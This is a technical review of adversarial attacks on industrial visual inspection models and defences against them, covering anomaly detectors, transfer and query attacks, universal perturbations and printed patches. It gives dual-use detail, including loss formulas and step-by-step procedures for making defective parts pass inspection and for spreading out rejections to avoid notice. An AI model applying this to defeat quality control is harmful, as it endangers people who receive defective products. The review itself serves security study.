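In an image of a scratched part, this attack lowers the anomaly score of the scratch and raises the score of the sound surface around it. The scratch may disappear from the detector's map of suspicious regions while the part still fails because of the surrounding surface. An attacker who wanted the defective part to pass inspection would drop the first term or reverse its sign.

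### Detectors with only a few reference images

The detector that Khan and Krawczyk attacked follows PatchCore but needs far fewer good parts. Its backbone is DINOv2, a vision foundation model (a general-purpose network) trained without labels on a very large collection of images. The detector divides each image into 1,024 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, so with four reference images the bank holds 4,096 entries. The image score is the average of the highest 1% of patch scores, about ten patches, so one patch whose score the attacker fails to lower doesn't necessarily get the part rejected.

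The tests used three datasets, MVTec AD (15 kinds of object and surface), VisA (12 kinds of product, including circuit boards) and MPDD (six kinds of metal part). The table gives the image AUROC with four reference images and a budget of 8 grey levels. The last column shows the results when the attacker took the defence into account.

| Benchmark | No attack | Attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked | Defended, adaptive attack |
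|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.977 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.895 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.763 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

Under attack and without a defence, a random defective part received a higher anomaly score than a random good one only about a quarter to a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. More reference images barely helped. On MVTec AD, the AUROC under attack was 0.208 with one image and 0.235 with eight. The attack also disrupted the map of defect locations. Per-region overlap, which measures how well the map covers each defect, weighting small and large defects equally, fell from 92.4% to 11.3% on MVTec AD.

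The defence has two parts. DINOv2 cuts each image along a fixed grid, and the attack's changes are fitted to that grid. The software therefore scores eight copies of the image, most of them shifted by up to 7 pixels, and takes the median score at each position. It then uses a second small network to try to restore features that an attack has distorted. This network was trained on the reference images and on noisy and attacked versions of them.

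The shifted copies may not be worth the extra computation at a station that only passes or rejects parts, since they require running the backbone eight times per image. Under the ordinary attack on MVTec AD, the restoring network alone reached an AUROC of 0.784, slightly better than the network and copies together, while the copies alone reached 0.537. The copies did improve the defect maps.

The gains shrink when the attacker prepares for the defence. An AUROC of 0.671 on MVTec AD is far better than 0.258, but the detector still misranks about a third of the pairs of good and defective parts, and on MPDD it is close to guessing. The defence's best feature is that it barely affects performance on unaltered images, with no drop in AUROC on MVTec AD and a drop of about 0.02 on the other two benchmarks.

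### Artificial defects for adversarial training

Adversarial training on only good parts can teach an anomaly detector to recognise a good part that an attacker has made look defective. But it gives the detector no examples of defective parts made to look good, which are the ones that cause escapes.

Nafez and colleagues tried to solve this problem by adapting existing detectors, with little success. Giving PatchCore an adversarially trained backbone raised its AUROC under attack on MVTec AD from 0.039 to only 0.143, and lowered its AUROC without an attack to 0.923. Adding attacked images of good parts to the memory bank didn't help. The best of the six detectors they adapted reached 0.267 under attack.

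The detector PatchGuard trains on pseudo-defects, which are artificial defects added to images of good parts. A pretrained classifier first finds the region of the image that probably contains the product. The software then picks a random point in that region, places a tilted rectangle on it and distorts the image inside the rectangle, for example by warping it or adding strong noise. The rectangle's sides are 5% to 30% as long as the image's. Because the software placed the distortion, the defective pixels are known exactly, and nobody has to collect or label real defects.

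PatchGuard then trains on four versions of each part: the good image, the same image with a pseudo-defect, and an attacked copy of each. The network is a vision transformer, which gives each patch an anomaly score using information from the other patches as well. The image score is the average of the five highest patch scores. An extra term in the loss makes the network use more of the other patches when it scores each one, so that a change to a few patches has less influence. Without that term, the AUROC under attack on MVTec AD was 0.607 instead of 0.711.

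The next table compares PatchGuard with ordinary PatchCore on five industrial benchmarks. Nafez and colleagues used 1,000 steps of PGD and changed each pixel by at most 8 grey levels. Each cell gives the AUROC without an attack, then under attack. The pixel AUROC is the probability that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random good one.

| Benchmark | PatchCore, image | PatchCore, pixel | PatchGuard, image | PatchGuard, pixel |
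|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.991 / 0.039 | 0.981 / 0.042 | 0.881 / 0.711 | 0.927 / 0.738 |
| VisA | 0.951 / 0.017 | 0.985 / 0.030 | 0.885 / 0.743 | 0.969 / 0.852 |
| BTAD (three industrial products) | 0.969 / 0.024 | 0.926 / 0.063 | 0.853 / 0.821 | 0.932 / 0.730 |
| MPDD | 0.913 / 0.068 | 0.985 / 0.019 | 0.854 / 0.686 | 0.938 / 0.866 |
| WFDD (woven fabric) | 0.963 / 0.039 | 0.981 / 0.021 | 0.842 / 0.650 | 0.946 / 0.716 |

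Detectors without a memory bank like PatchCore's can also be vulnerable. Nafez and colleagues attacked six other detectors that weren't designed to resist attacks, and none scored above 0.14 on MVTec AD. DRAEM, which reconstructs the image as the vial-line detector does, fell from 0.980 to 0.051.

Khan and Krawczyk report that their defended detector beats PatchGuard on MVTec AD under attack, with an AUROC of 0.762 against 0.683 in their own run of PatchGuard. Nafez and colleagues obtained 0.711 for PatchGuard under a much longer attack. Because an attack on PatchGuard already targets the whole model, the fairer figure for Khan and Krawczyk's detector is the 0.671 from the adaptive attack. On that comparison PatchGuard is slightly ahead under attack, though it is well behind on unaltered images.

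### Separating good parts from pseudo-defects

COBRA, a detector by Mirzaei and colleagues, also learns from pseudo-defects, but it scores the whole image and doesn't locate the defect. It makes each pseudo-defect by applying at least two strong distortions to a good image, such as shuffling its quarters, erasing a rectangle or pasting one area over another. Because some distortions leave the part looking normal, COBRA compares each result with the good images and tries again if it still looks too much like them. Without this check, its AUROC under attack on MVTec AD fell from 0.751 to 0.682.

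COBRA is trained to arrange images by similarity. The usual method, contrastive learning, pulls two lightly altered versions of the same image together and pushes all other pairs apart, which undesirably includes pairs of good parts. Mirzaei and colleagues call these spurious negative pairs and argue that they narrow the gap between good and defective parts. Their loss puts extra weight on pushing each good image away from its own pseudo-defective version. Under attack, the AUROC was 0.587 with ordinary contrastive learning, 0.682 with the new loss, and 0.751 with an added good-or-defective classifier. COBRA scores a new part by how closely it resembles the most similar good image from training.

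COBRA's pseudo-defects matter more than its choice of loss. When Mirzaei and colleagues adapted it to train without them, its AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.576 on unaltered images and 0.108 under attack.

COBRA's headline figures come from an attack with a budget of 2 grey levels, a quarter of the budget used for PatchGuard, and 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The attack lowered COBRA's AUROC from 0.891 to 0.751 on MVTec AD and from 0.752 to 0.738 on VisA. At 8 grey levels, its AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.342. PatchGuard scored 0.803 at 2 grey levels and 0.711 at 8, but Nafez and colleagues retrained it for each budget, whereas COBRA was trained only for smaller changes. COBRA also uses a convolutional network, and PatchGuard's score at 8 grey levels fell to 0.276 when Nafez and colleagues replaced its transformer with one.

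### The cost on unaltered images

Both teams also trained their detectors without attacked images, which shows how much of the drop in performance on unaltered images comes from adversarial training. The table gives the image AUROC on unaltered images.

| Detector and benchmark | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, MVTec AD | 0.947 | 0.881 | 0.066 |
| PatchGuard, VisA | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.054 |
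| PatchGuard, BTAD | 0.913 | 0.853 | 0.060 |
| COBRA, MVTec AD | 0.952 | 0.891 | 0.061 |
| COBRA, VisA | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.029 |

PatchGuard and COBRA did not resist attacks when they were trained with pseudo-defects but without adversarial training. Under attack, their AUROCs on MVTec AD were 0.129 and 0.058, respectively. The detectors need both pseudo-defects and adversarial training to resist attacks.

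On unaltered images from MVTec AD, PatchCore ranks 0.9% of pairs of good and defective images wrongly and PatchGuard 11.9%, about 13 times as many. Nafez and colleagues call a slight loss on unaltered images generally acceptable, but the more relevant comparison for a factory is with the detector it would otherwise use. A factory that chose PatchGuard over PatchCore would have lower accuracy every day, whether or not anyone attacked it. The results also differ widely between products. On screws, PatchGuard's AUROC without an attack is 0.554, hardly better than guessing, while PatchCore's is 0.981. One possible reason is that PatchGuard's pseudo-defects are too large. They are rectangles about 11 to 67 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, whereas damage to a screw's thread or tip can be much smaller.

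### Attacks that raised the score

In some results, detectors score higher under attack than without one. PatchGuard's AUROC rose from 0.718 to 0.796 on capsules, and COBRA's from 0.607 to 0.849 on carpet. An optimal attack couldn't raise AUROC, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

For PatchGuard, the cause may be the region-by-region attack. Raising the scores of a defective capsule's sound regions can raise its five highest patch scores, which makes the capsule more likely to fail inspection. COBRA has no patch scores, so this can't explain its carpet result, where the attack probably got stuck. Replacing the figures for such categories with their unattacked values would lower the averages on MVTec AD only slightly, to about 0.705 for PatchGuard and 0.735 for COBRA. But a weak attack may also have left scores too high in other categories, where they fell and nothing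 looked wrong.

Nafez and colleagues also describe an attack closer to what someone trying to get a defective part past inspection would do. It changes only the scores of the part's defective regions, leaving the sound ones alone, so that the map looks like a good part's. They say that PatchGuard withstands such attacks, but they don't give separate figures for them.

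## When an attack made on one model works on another

A factory normally keeps its inspection model private, so an outsider can't calculate how each pixel affects the score. They can instead do the calculation on a surrogate model and rely on the resulting attack also working on the factory's model. This tends to work best when the two models share a backbone. Many anomaly detectors use backbones that anyone can download, including networks trained on ImageNet and DINOv2, as Khan and Krawczyk describe.

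### Why two models make the same mistake

Two linear models can show how transfer works. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, changing each pixel by up to 2 grey levels could lower the score by at most 0.78. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has weights of the same size, and their signs match those of the factory's model at 75% of the pixels. An attack computed on the surrogate then lowers the factory model's score at 7,500 pixels and raises it at 2,500, so the score drops by half the maximum, or 0.39. The defective part in that example needed a drop of only 0.23 to pass, so agreement at 65% of the pixels would have been enough. Two unrelated models would agree at about half the pixels, and the effects would cancel out.

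Researchers have offered two related explanations for why real networks agree this much. The first concerns decision boundaries, the places where a small change to an image changes the network's answer. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that one fixed pattern could mislead a network on most images and also worked well on other networks. They concluded that the decision boundaries around different images are geometrically correlated. If two networks also have similar boundaries, a change that pushes an image across one will often push it across the other.

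The second explanation is that the networks use the same features. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* that networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights inherit the original network's vulnerability. They traced this to non-robust features, patterns that help a network classify images but can be altered by tiny pixel changes.

Medical images are closer to inspection images than everyday photographs are. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reports that, on eye and radiology images, attacks transferred much better between networks pretrained on ImageNet than between networks trained from scratch. On pathology images the effect was reversed, and pretraining didn't improve accuracy. Pretraining improved accuracy most on the eye images, where attacks also transferred best. Three datasets can't establish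 a rule, but they suggest that the inspection tasks where ImageNet pretraining most improves accuracy are also those where it most helps attacks transfer.

### An attack that needs only the backbone

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied what an attacker can do with the backbone alone. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones on four image collections. Two contained small everyday pictures (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 categories), one contained flowers and one contained pets. For some classifiers they retrained all the weights, and for others they trained only newly added final layers. They treated each classifier as a private target and attacked it using other classifiers built on the same backbone, in about 20,000 combinations.

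Their simplest method, the backbone attack, doesn't use a surrogate classifier at all. It tries to make the backbone's features for the altered image *x′* as different as possible from those for the original image *x*:

*L*(*x*, *x′*) = 1 − cos(*B*(*x*), *B*(*x′*)).

*B*(*x*) is the list of features that the backbone computes for an image *x*. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker uses PGD to increase the cosine distance between the original image's features and the altered image's, then gives the final image to the private model. The attacker has to start from a slightly noisy copy, because the distance is at its minimum at the original image and the gradient there is zero.

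Arakelyan and colleagues report that this attack transferred better than almost all attacks that used surrogate classifiers, and was nearly as effective as a white-box attack. In a separate test with one backbone, knowing the backbone's weights helped the attacker at least as much as knowing everything about how the target was trained except its final weights.

The backbone attack's success rates appear only in charts, but the paper prints average transfer rates for each backbone. These range from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10, 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100, 25% to 50% on flowers and 44% to 50% on pets. They probably overstate how well the attacks work, because they count images that the target would have got wrong anyway. For the five backbones pretrained to colour greyscale pictures, the rates are 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time,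 so those classifiers may have worked badly even before the attack.

The paper's claim that the backbone attack beats strong black-box methods is also weaker than it sounds, because the black-box method in the comparison could submit only 10 altered versions of each image to the target. The paper gives the usual range as 1,000 to 100,000.

### Pushing an image towards the wanted verdict

The backbone attack moves an image's features away from their original position but doesn't control where they end up, which is a problem for an attacker who wants an escape. If the factory uses a memory-bank detector, a scratched part's features already lie far from those of good parts, and moving them in an arbitrary direction will probably leave them far away. The same attack on a good part would probably cause a false reject.

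In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing the direction helps. They attacked detectors that label a picture as real or computer-generated. Each detector had a small private classifier and a frozen public backbone, which was either DINOv2, CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) or Swin (a vision transformer).

In their attack, the attacker first trains a small stand-in for the private classifier, using the public backbone and their own labelled pictures. The stand-in learns one reference point for "real" and another for "fake", and places each picture near the correct one. PGD then raises

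*J* = ‖*v* − *t*₁‖ − ‖*v* − *t*₂‖,

where *v* is the picture's position, *t*₁ the reference point for its true label and *t*₂ the point for the other label. This moves the picture away from the true label and towards the wrong one. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures that each attack turned into errors, at a budget of 8 grey levels.

| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
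| White-box PGD | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Backbone attack | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Backbone attack through one extra trained layer | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Attack with a stand-in classifier | 100% | 99% | 56% |

Nine-tenths of the test pictures were fakes, so these rates probably reflect mainly how often a fake passed as real, which corresponds to a defective part passing as good. The attack using the stand-in succeeded about twice as often as the backbone attack and nearly as often as a white-box attack.

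The attack on the CLIP detector succeeded 98.5% of the time when the attacker had only 100 real and 100 fake pictures from the detector's own training set. With 10,000 of each, it succeeded 100% of the time if the pictures came from that training set, 85% if they came from a different dataset, and 70% if the attacker also didn't know how the detector's training pictures had been varied, for example by blurring or cropping.

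The white-box attack cut DINOv2's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.32, which is worse than guessing, even though DINOv2 looks more resistant in the table. Khan and Krawczyk's white-box attack had a similar effect on their DINOv2 anomaly detector at the same budget. A factory therefore shouldn't count on DINOv2 to protect it from an attacker who has access to the backbone.

Guessing the wrong backbone lowers the attacker's success rate much more. Attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin about 56% of the time, but attacks computed on either of them fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. Attacks computed on DINOv2 transferred to CLIP or Swin about 30% of the time.

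### Transfer between defect detectors

The backbone also matters for networks that draw boxes around objects. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested eleven models that find or outline objects in road scenes. They attacked each model with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 grey levels, then gave the altered images to all the others. The table shows how the attacks affected one of them, a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, which had an mAP of 30.2 out of 100 on unaltered images. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are versions of one convolutional network with 50 and 101 layers, while PVT and Swin are transformers.

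| Detector the attack was computed on | Backbone | Target's mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | ResNet-50 | 0.18 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 0.34 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 3.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.7 |
| RetinaNet | PVT | 11.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin | 18.4 |

An attack computed on a different type of detector with the same backbone was almost as damaging as one computed on the target itself. An attack computed on the same type of detector with a Swin backbone left the target with 61% of its mAP. However, a shared backbone doesn't guarantee nearly equal damage. Attacks computed on two outlining models with ResNet-50 backbones left the target with an mAP of 8.8.

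An outsider attacking a factory's model would probably have less success than in these tests, because all eleven models were fine-tuned on the same driving images, while a factory's training images are usually private. The attack also raised the general training loss, so it produced false boxes as well as hiding real objects. In inspection, a false box would get a part rejected.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports strong transfer even between quite different detectors. Images altered to fool YOLOv8x, the largest of five YOLO versions, reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 27.9 to 5.3 and that of a Swin detector from 32.5 to 8.6. Images altered to fool the smallest version, YOLOv8n, reduced the mAP of YOLOv8x only from 40.0 to 29.5. The attack does not limit how much each pixel can change, and it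 altered images more when the model being attacked was larger, so the better transfer from YOLOv8x may be partly due to stronger alterations.

### One pattern for every part

The attacks above compute a new change for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern *δ* that the attacker computes in advance and adds to all of them. The usual method takes *n* sample images and looks for the pattern that maximises the average loss,

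(1/*n*) Σₖ *J*(*xₖ* + *δ*, *yₖ*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

An attacker who can alter the image stream then needs only one addition per pixel, which is fast enough for any production line.

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make such patterns transfer better. Before each update of the pattern, the method slightly adjusts the surrogate's weights and the sample images to make the original answers harder to change. The pattern has to overcome these harder cases, so it depends less on the details of one network.

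With changes limited to 10 grey levels, the patterns changed an average of 95.9% of predictions on the networks they were computed on. A pattern computed on ResNet-152 changed 50% to 81% of predictions on four other networks. With 500 sample images instead of 10,000, the range was 51% to 78%, so an attacker doesn't need a large collection. Computing the pattern on one network took less than two and a half hours, and an attacker has to do it only once.

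An attacker may not need any images like those the target model inspects. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son generate training images from the adversarial pattern as it develops. A pattern they made using ResNet-50 changed 42% to 71% of predictions on three other networks when each pixel could change by up to 10 grey levels, and 29% to 54% when the limit was 8. It was less effective against vision transformers. They note that such patterns can be visible on large plain surfaces, which many industrial parts have.

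These rates count every changed prediction, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a change from one dog breed to another is a success. An attacker who wants escapes would use images of defective parts and minimise their average excess over the reject threshold,

(1/*n*) Σₖ max(0, *s*(*xₖ* + *δ*) − *τ*).

It is unclear whether this is easier or harder than fooling an ImageNet classifier, and neither study tested inspection images. Parts on a production line appear in nearly the same position and light, so their images vary much less than ImageNet photographs, which should make a fixed pattern more effective. But the same pattern would have to hide a scratch or dent wherever it occurs.

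### What accepted and rejected parts reveal

A query attack learns from the private model's answers. Some query attacks need the score, but a decision-based attack needs only the verdict. A typical one works as follows:

1. Start with an image that the model accepts, such as a picture of a good part.
2. Blend it gradually into the picture of the defective part, and use a binary search to find the point where the verdict changes.
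3. Submit many slightly different images around that point. The verdicts show which changes keep the image on the accepted side, and averaging them gives an estimate of the gradient.
4. Take a step in that direction and return to step 2, until the image looks like the defective part but still passes.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that newer decision-based attacks need 10 to 1,000 times fewer queries than the first ones. But the range of 1,000 to 100,000 queries that Arakelyan and colleagues give is per image. If an insider could submit image files to a station and get a verdict every 500 milliseconds, the interval between strips on the vial line, attacking one image would take between 8 minutes and 14 hours.

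An outsider learns only one verdict per part, perhaps days later, and each verdict concerns a different part instead of a slightly altered image of the same one. Ordinary production results therefore can't guide such an attack, even if the outsider sees thousands of them.

Rejections can also reveal an attacker. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note that systems built to filter out bad inputs often respond to them, for instance by suspending the user's account. They designed attacks that trigger 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer rejections, though some need many more queries overall. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the remaining few hundred rejections are still more than enough to alert defenders. Factories expect some rejects, so a patient insider could spread them over several shifts, but a few hundred within minutes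 would be hard to miss.

Accepted and rejected parts may be more useful for training a surrogate. A supplier who gets rejected parts back could photograph 100 of them and 100 accepted ones, then train a surrogate on a backbone the factory is likely to use, as Musso and colleagues did with real and fake pictures. The supplier's camera and lighting would differ from the factory's, so the success rates of 70% to 85% with pictures from a different dataset are probably a better guide than the best result, although those attacks used 20,000 pictures, not 200. None of these studies tried this with industrial parts.

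### Fine-tuning, cameras and the choice of verdict

Fine-tuning the whole backbone gives a factory some protection. In Arakelyan and colleagues' experiments, attacks through surrogate classifiers were much weaker when all the target model's weights had been retrained. They were also weaker on images of flowers and pets, whose narrower range of subjects is closer to a factory's products. The backbone attack reportedly worked well even on fully retrained models, but without printed success rates it is hard to say how well. Musso and colleagues haven't yet tested fully retrained detectors.

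Many inspection models don't have this protection. The needle station's shaft classifier keeps most of its backbone frozen, and PatchCore freezes its entire backbone. Mirzaei and colleagues considered the pretrained features so vulnerable that they chose not to build a robust detector on them.

The camera and its software are another obstacle. In the transfer experiments above, the surrogate and the target received the same image file. An outsider usually doesn't know how the station crops, shrinks and brightens its images. Shifting images by a few pixels weakened the attack on Khan and Krawczyk's detector, so even a small misalignment can matter. Transfer is therefore most useful to an attacker who can read and alter the station's image files but can't obtain the model.

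A third limit is that attacks aimed at one chosen class usually transfer less well than attacks meant to cause any wrong answer. With 1,000 categories, two networks may both stop labeling a picture as a cat but give it different new labels. With only the labels "good" and "defective", the two kinds of attack are usually the same, because there is only one wrong label. The results on real and fake pictures suggest that this limit gives such a classifier little protection.

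An anomaly detector also gives only two verdicts, but it accepts only the narrow range of images that closely resemble good parts and rejects everything else. To get a defective part accepted, an attacker has to move its image into that range. They could buy some good parts, photograph them and build their own memory bank with the public backbone, then use PGD to move each patch of the defective part's image towards its nearest entry in that bank. Khan and Krawczyk gave their attacker the factory's own bank, so their results don't show how well a homemade one would work.

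## Printed patterns, projected light and stickers on the lens

An attacker who can't access a station's image files can still change the images its camera takes by sticking a printed pattern on the part, projecting light onto it or putting something on the lens. For example, a supplier who wants a customer to accept defective parts controls the parts but not the customer's computers.

Physical attacks are usually visible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, surveyed more than 100 studies and found that most of these attacks use patches rather than faint noise, because a very small change may not survive being printed and photographed.

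### Between the file and the camera

Wang and colleagues divide the path from the attacker's file to the model into two stages, manufacturing and re-sampling. In symbols, the model receives

*x′* = *x* + *R*(*M*(*δ*), *c*),

where *x* is the ordinary image, *δ* the pattern in the attacker's file, *M* the printing, *R* the photographing and *c* the conditions at that moment. In an attack on image files, *M* and *R* drop out.

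A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. A low-resolution printer also loses fine detail, and rough paper takes ink less evenly than smooth paper. A shiny sticker can reflect the lamp as a white spot that hides the pattern there.

Photographing the pattern changes it again. Its size and place in the image depend on how the part sits, and its colours depend on the lamp. The lens blurs neighbouring dots together, the sensor adds noise, and the station's software shrinks the picture. At Bosch's needle station, each pixel that the shaft classifier receives covers about 6 by 5 camera pixels, so finer detail mostly averages out.

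In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured the losses from printing and photographing patterns. They printed patterns on a professional machine costing about $35,000 and photographed them with three cameras. On average, 99% of the pixels differed from the file. They also photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds under constant laboratory light, and 78% of the pixels changed between pictures. These percentages exaggerate the problem, because a change of one grey level counts as much as a large one. Colour errors from printing are probably more harmful than random noise, since they can shift whole areas of a pattern in the same direction.

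Biton and colleagues tested patterns meant to hide five objects, including a cup and a model car, from two object detectors. Without a pattern, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97. Pasting the patterns into the image files lowered it to 0.66, but sticking printed copies on the objects lowered it only to 0.90. At a confidence threshold of 0.50, the pasted patterns would have hidden the object in two of the ten tests, and the printed ones in none.

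Part of this gap may come from the choice of attack. One of the two methods was DPatch, and Schack, Petrovic and Saukh point out in *Breaking the Illusion* that its inventors initially tested it only on digital images. An attacker who expects to print a pattern can design it to allow for the losses.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard preparation is expectation over transformation. It computes one pattern over many simulated photographs, so that the pattern doesn't depend on the exact conditions in any of them. An attacker who wants an escape looks for the pattern *p* that minimises

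E[max(0, *s*(*A*(*p*, *x*, *t*)) − *τ*)] + *λ*₁ · NPS(*p*) + *λ*₂ · TV(*p*).

*A* applies a random transformation *t* to the pattern and pastes it into an image *x* of a defective part. E is the average over images and transformations, so the first term is the average amount by which the score *s* exceeds the reject threshold *τ*. The other two terms penalise unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes, with weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂.

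Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used a similar formula to hide cars from a detector that searches aerial photographs, except that they minimised the detector's highest confidence. Adapted to inspection, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect images of defective parts and start with a random pattern.
2. Choose a random scale, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise level. Du and colleagues rotated their patterns by up to 20 degrees either way and varied the contrast between 80% and 120%.
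3. Apply these changes to the pattern and paste it into an image where it would sit on the real part.
4. Run the model on the image and add the penalties to its excess score.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to the pattern's pixels and adjust them. The model's weights stay as they are.
6. Repeat from step 2 with other images and other random choices, then print the result.

Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and an attacker has two candidate patterns. With the part exactly in place, pattern A lowers the part's score to 0.10 and pattern B lowers it to 0.36. If the part sits slightly askew, the scores are 0.55 and 0.38, and under a dimmer lamp they are 0.58 and 0.37. Pattern A lowers the score much further on the original image, but the part is rejected in the other two cases. Pattern A's average excess over the threshold is 0.11 and pattern B's is zero, so the method selects B.

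The penalty for unprintable colours is the non-printability score,

NPS(*p*) = Σ min ‖*pᵤᵥ* − *c*‖, taken over all printable colours *c*,

where *pᵤᵥ* is the colour of the pixel in column *u* and row *v*. If a pixel should be pure blue, (0, 0, 1), and the closest colour the printer can make is (0.2, 0.2, 0.7), that pixel adds 0.41 to the penalty.

The penalty for abrupt changes is the total variation,

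TV(*p*) = Σ √((*pᵤ,ᵥ* − *pᵤ₊₁,ᵥ*)² + (*pᵤ,ᵥ* − *pᵤ,ᵥ₊₁*)²),

summed over all pixels and colour channels. A pixel with brightness 0.9 adds 1.13 if its neighbours to the right and below are both at 0.1, but only 0.14 if they are at 0.8. The penalty therefore favours patches of similar colour, which survive blurring and shrinking better than isolated dots.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the weight of this smoothness penalty. Without it, their pattern reduced the detector's confidence in cars by 33%. A weight of 1.0 raised the reduction to 81%, but at 40 the pattern became an almost uniform colour and the reduction fell to 47%. The tests used image files, so better printing can't explain the gain. Scaling and rotating the pattern probably removed fine detail much as a camera would.

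### Printed patterns around cars and on tabletops

Woo and Lee compared a pattern the size of a large poster on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. The table shows their results on image files of a street viewed from about 40 metres up, and results for printed patterns photographed in the same street. The detector's mAP is out of 100, and confidence is its score for whether an object is present.

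| Pattern | mAP, image files | Fall in confidence, image files | Fall in confidence, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | – | – |
| Random, on the roof | 20.0 | 29% | – |
| Computed, on the roof | 6.0 | 73% | 66–80% |
| Random, around the car | 27.3 | 21% | – |
| Computed, around the car | 7.5 | 86% | 25–57% |

The strips around the car worked best on image files, but the roof pattern worked best in the street. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt them, while a roof pattern moves with the car. However, they cite Du and colleagues for the printed results, which appear to be that team's older measurements, so the comparison may involve different patterns rather than the same ones before and after printing. The roof pattern's success in the street also didn't carry over reliably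 to a car park, where it reduced confidence by anywhere from 25% to 79%.

A random pattern on the roof accounted for nearly three quarters of the total fall in mAP but less than half of the fall in confidence. In inspection too, a sticker that covers part of an object can make the object harder to recognise even if the sticker's pattern was not computed to fool the model, and a sticker over a scratch hides the scratch from people as well as from networks.

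Schack and colleagues tested when a printed pattern can keep a YOLOv3 detector from detecting objects that the pattern doesn't cover. They made the pattern with an ordinary printer and placed it in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects. Larger versions worked better, and most tests used one a quarter as wide as the image. Tilting the pattern by up to 40 degrees did little harm, but it failed when they turned it by more than about 20 degrees within the image plane. In tests on image files, it also stopped working when its edge was more than about 400 pixels from the object.

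Lighting caused the largest difference between printed and pasted patterns. With the camera's exposure fixed, the printed pattern lost its effect once the picture was so bright that pixels reached their maximum value, while the pasted pattern worked at every brightness tested. Under one coloured lamp, the detector's mAP was 0.40 with the printed pattern but 0.14 in the digital imitation of the same scene. This gap remained even though Schack and colleagues had trained a small neural network to match the imitation to the real photograph. Expectation over transformation relies on such imitations, so it can prepare a pattern only for changes the attacker knows how to simulate.

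### A robot arm and a checkout

An attack on an industrial machine lost less of its effect in the physical world. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (2022), Jia, Poskitt and colleagues attacked a Universal Robots UR10e, a common factory arm. The arm used a YOLOv3 detector to find a card in a person's hand and grip it. The researchers knew the detector's weights and stuck a printed pattern on the card.

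The researchers computed the pattern from 50 images of different cards, angles and distances, and pasted it at random positions and sizes. They also scanned a printed copy, measured how its colours differed from those in the file, and corrected the file before the final print. This compensates for the printer's colour errors instead of only avoiding colours it can't produce.

A pattern designed only to disrupt the detector succeeded in 18 of 20 runs. In another 20 runs, a pattern meant to direct the gripper to the person's hand succeeded five times. These rates of 90% and 25% are close to the 100% and 23% that Jia and colleagues measured on image files. But the file tests used a lenient standard for the first attack, counting any movement of the card's detected centre as a success, even half a pixel.

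Hiding a defect resembles the easier of these two tasks, but the arm's control logic helped the attacker. The gripper closes only if the card's detected position stays the same for two seconds, so a pattern that makes the position jump is enough to stop it. Jia and colleagues found that the gripper could fail even when the detector drew the correct box. Many inspection stations, by contrast, reject a part after a single finding, so a pattern would have to hide the defect in every frame.

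A pattern can also be much smaller if the objects normally carry labels. *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a classifier that recognises groceries at a cashierless checkout. The pattern covered 32 by 32 pixels of a 512 by 512 image, about 0.4% of its area, and could pass for one of the tags or brand stickers already on the goods.

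The researchers wanted one pattern that would work on all 200 products, a patch version of a universal perturbation. They extracted textures from images that the classifier found difficult, because these lie close to its decision boundaries. They then refined the pattern on 15 artificial images per product, each generated to match what the classifier most strongly associates with that product. They simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting to prepare the pattern for real-world use, and they report that it fooled image recognition at Taobao and JD, two large online shops.

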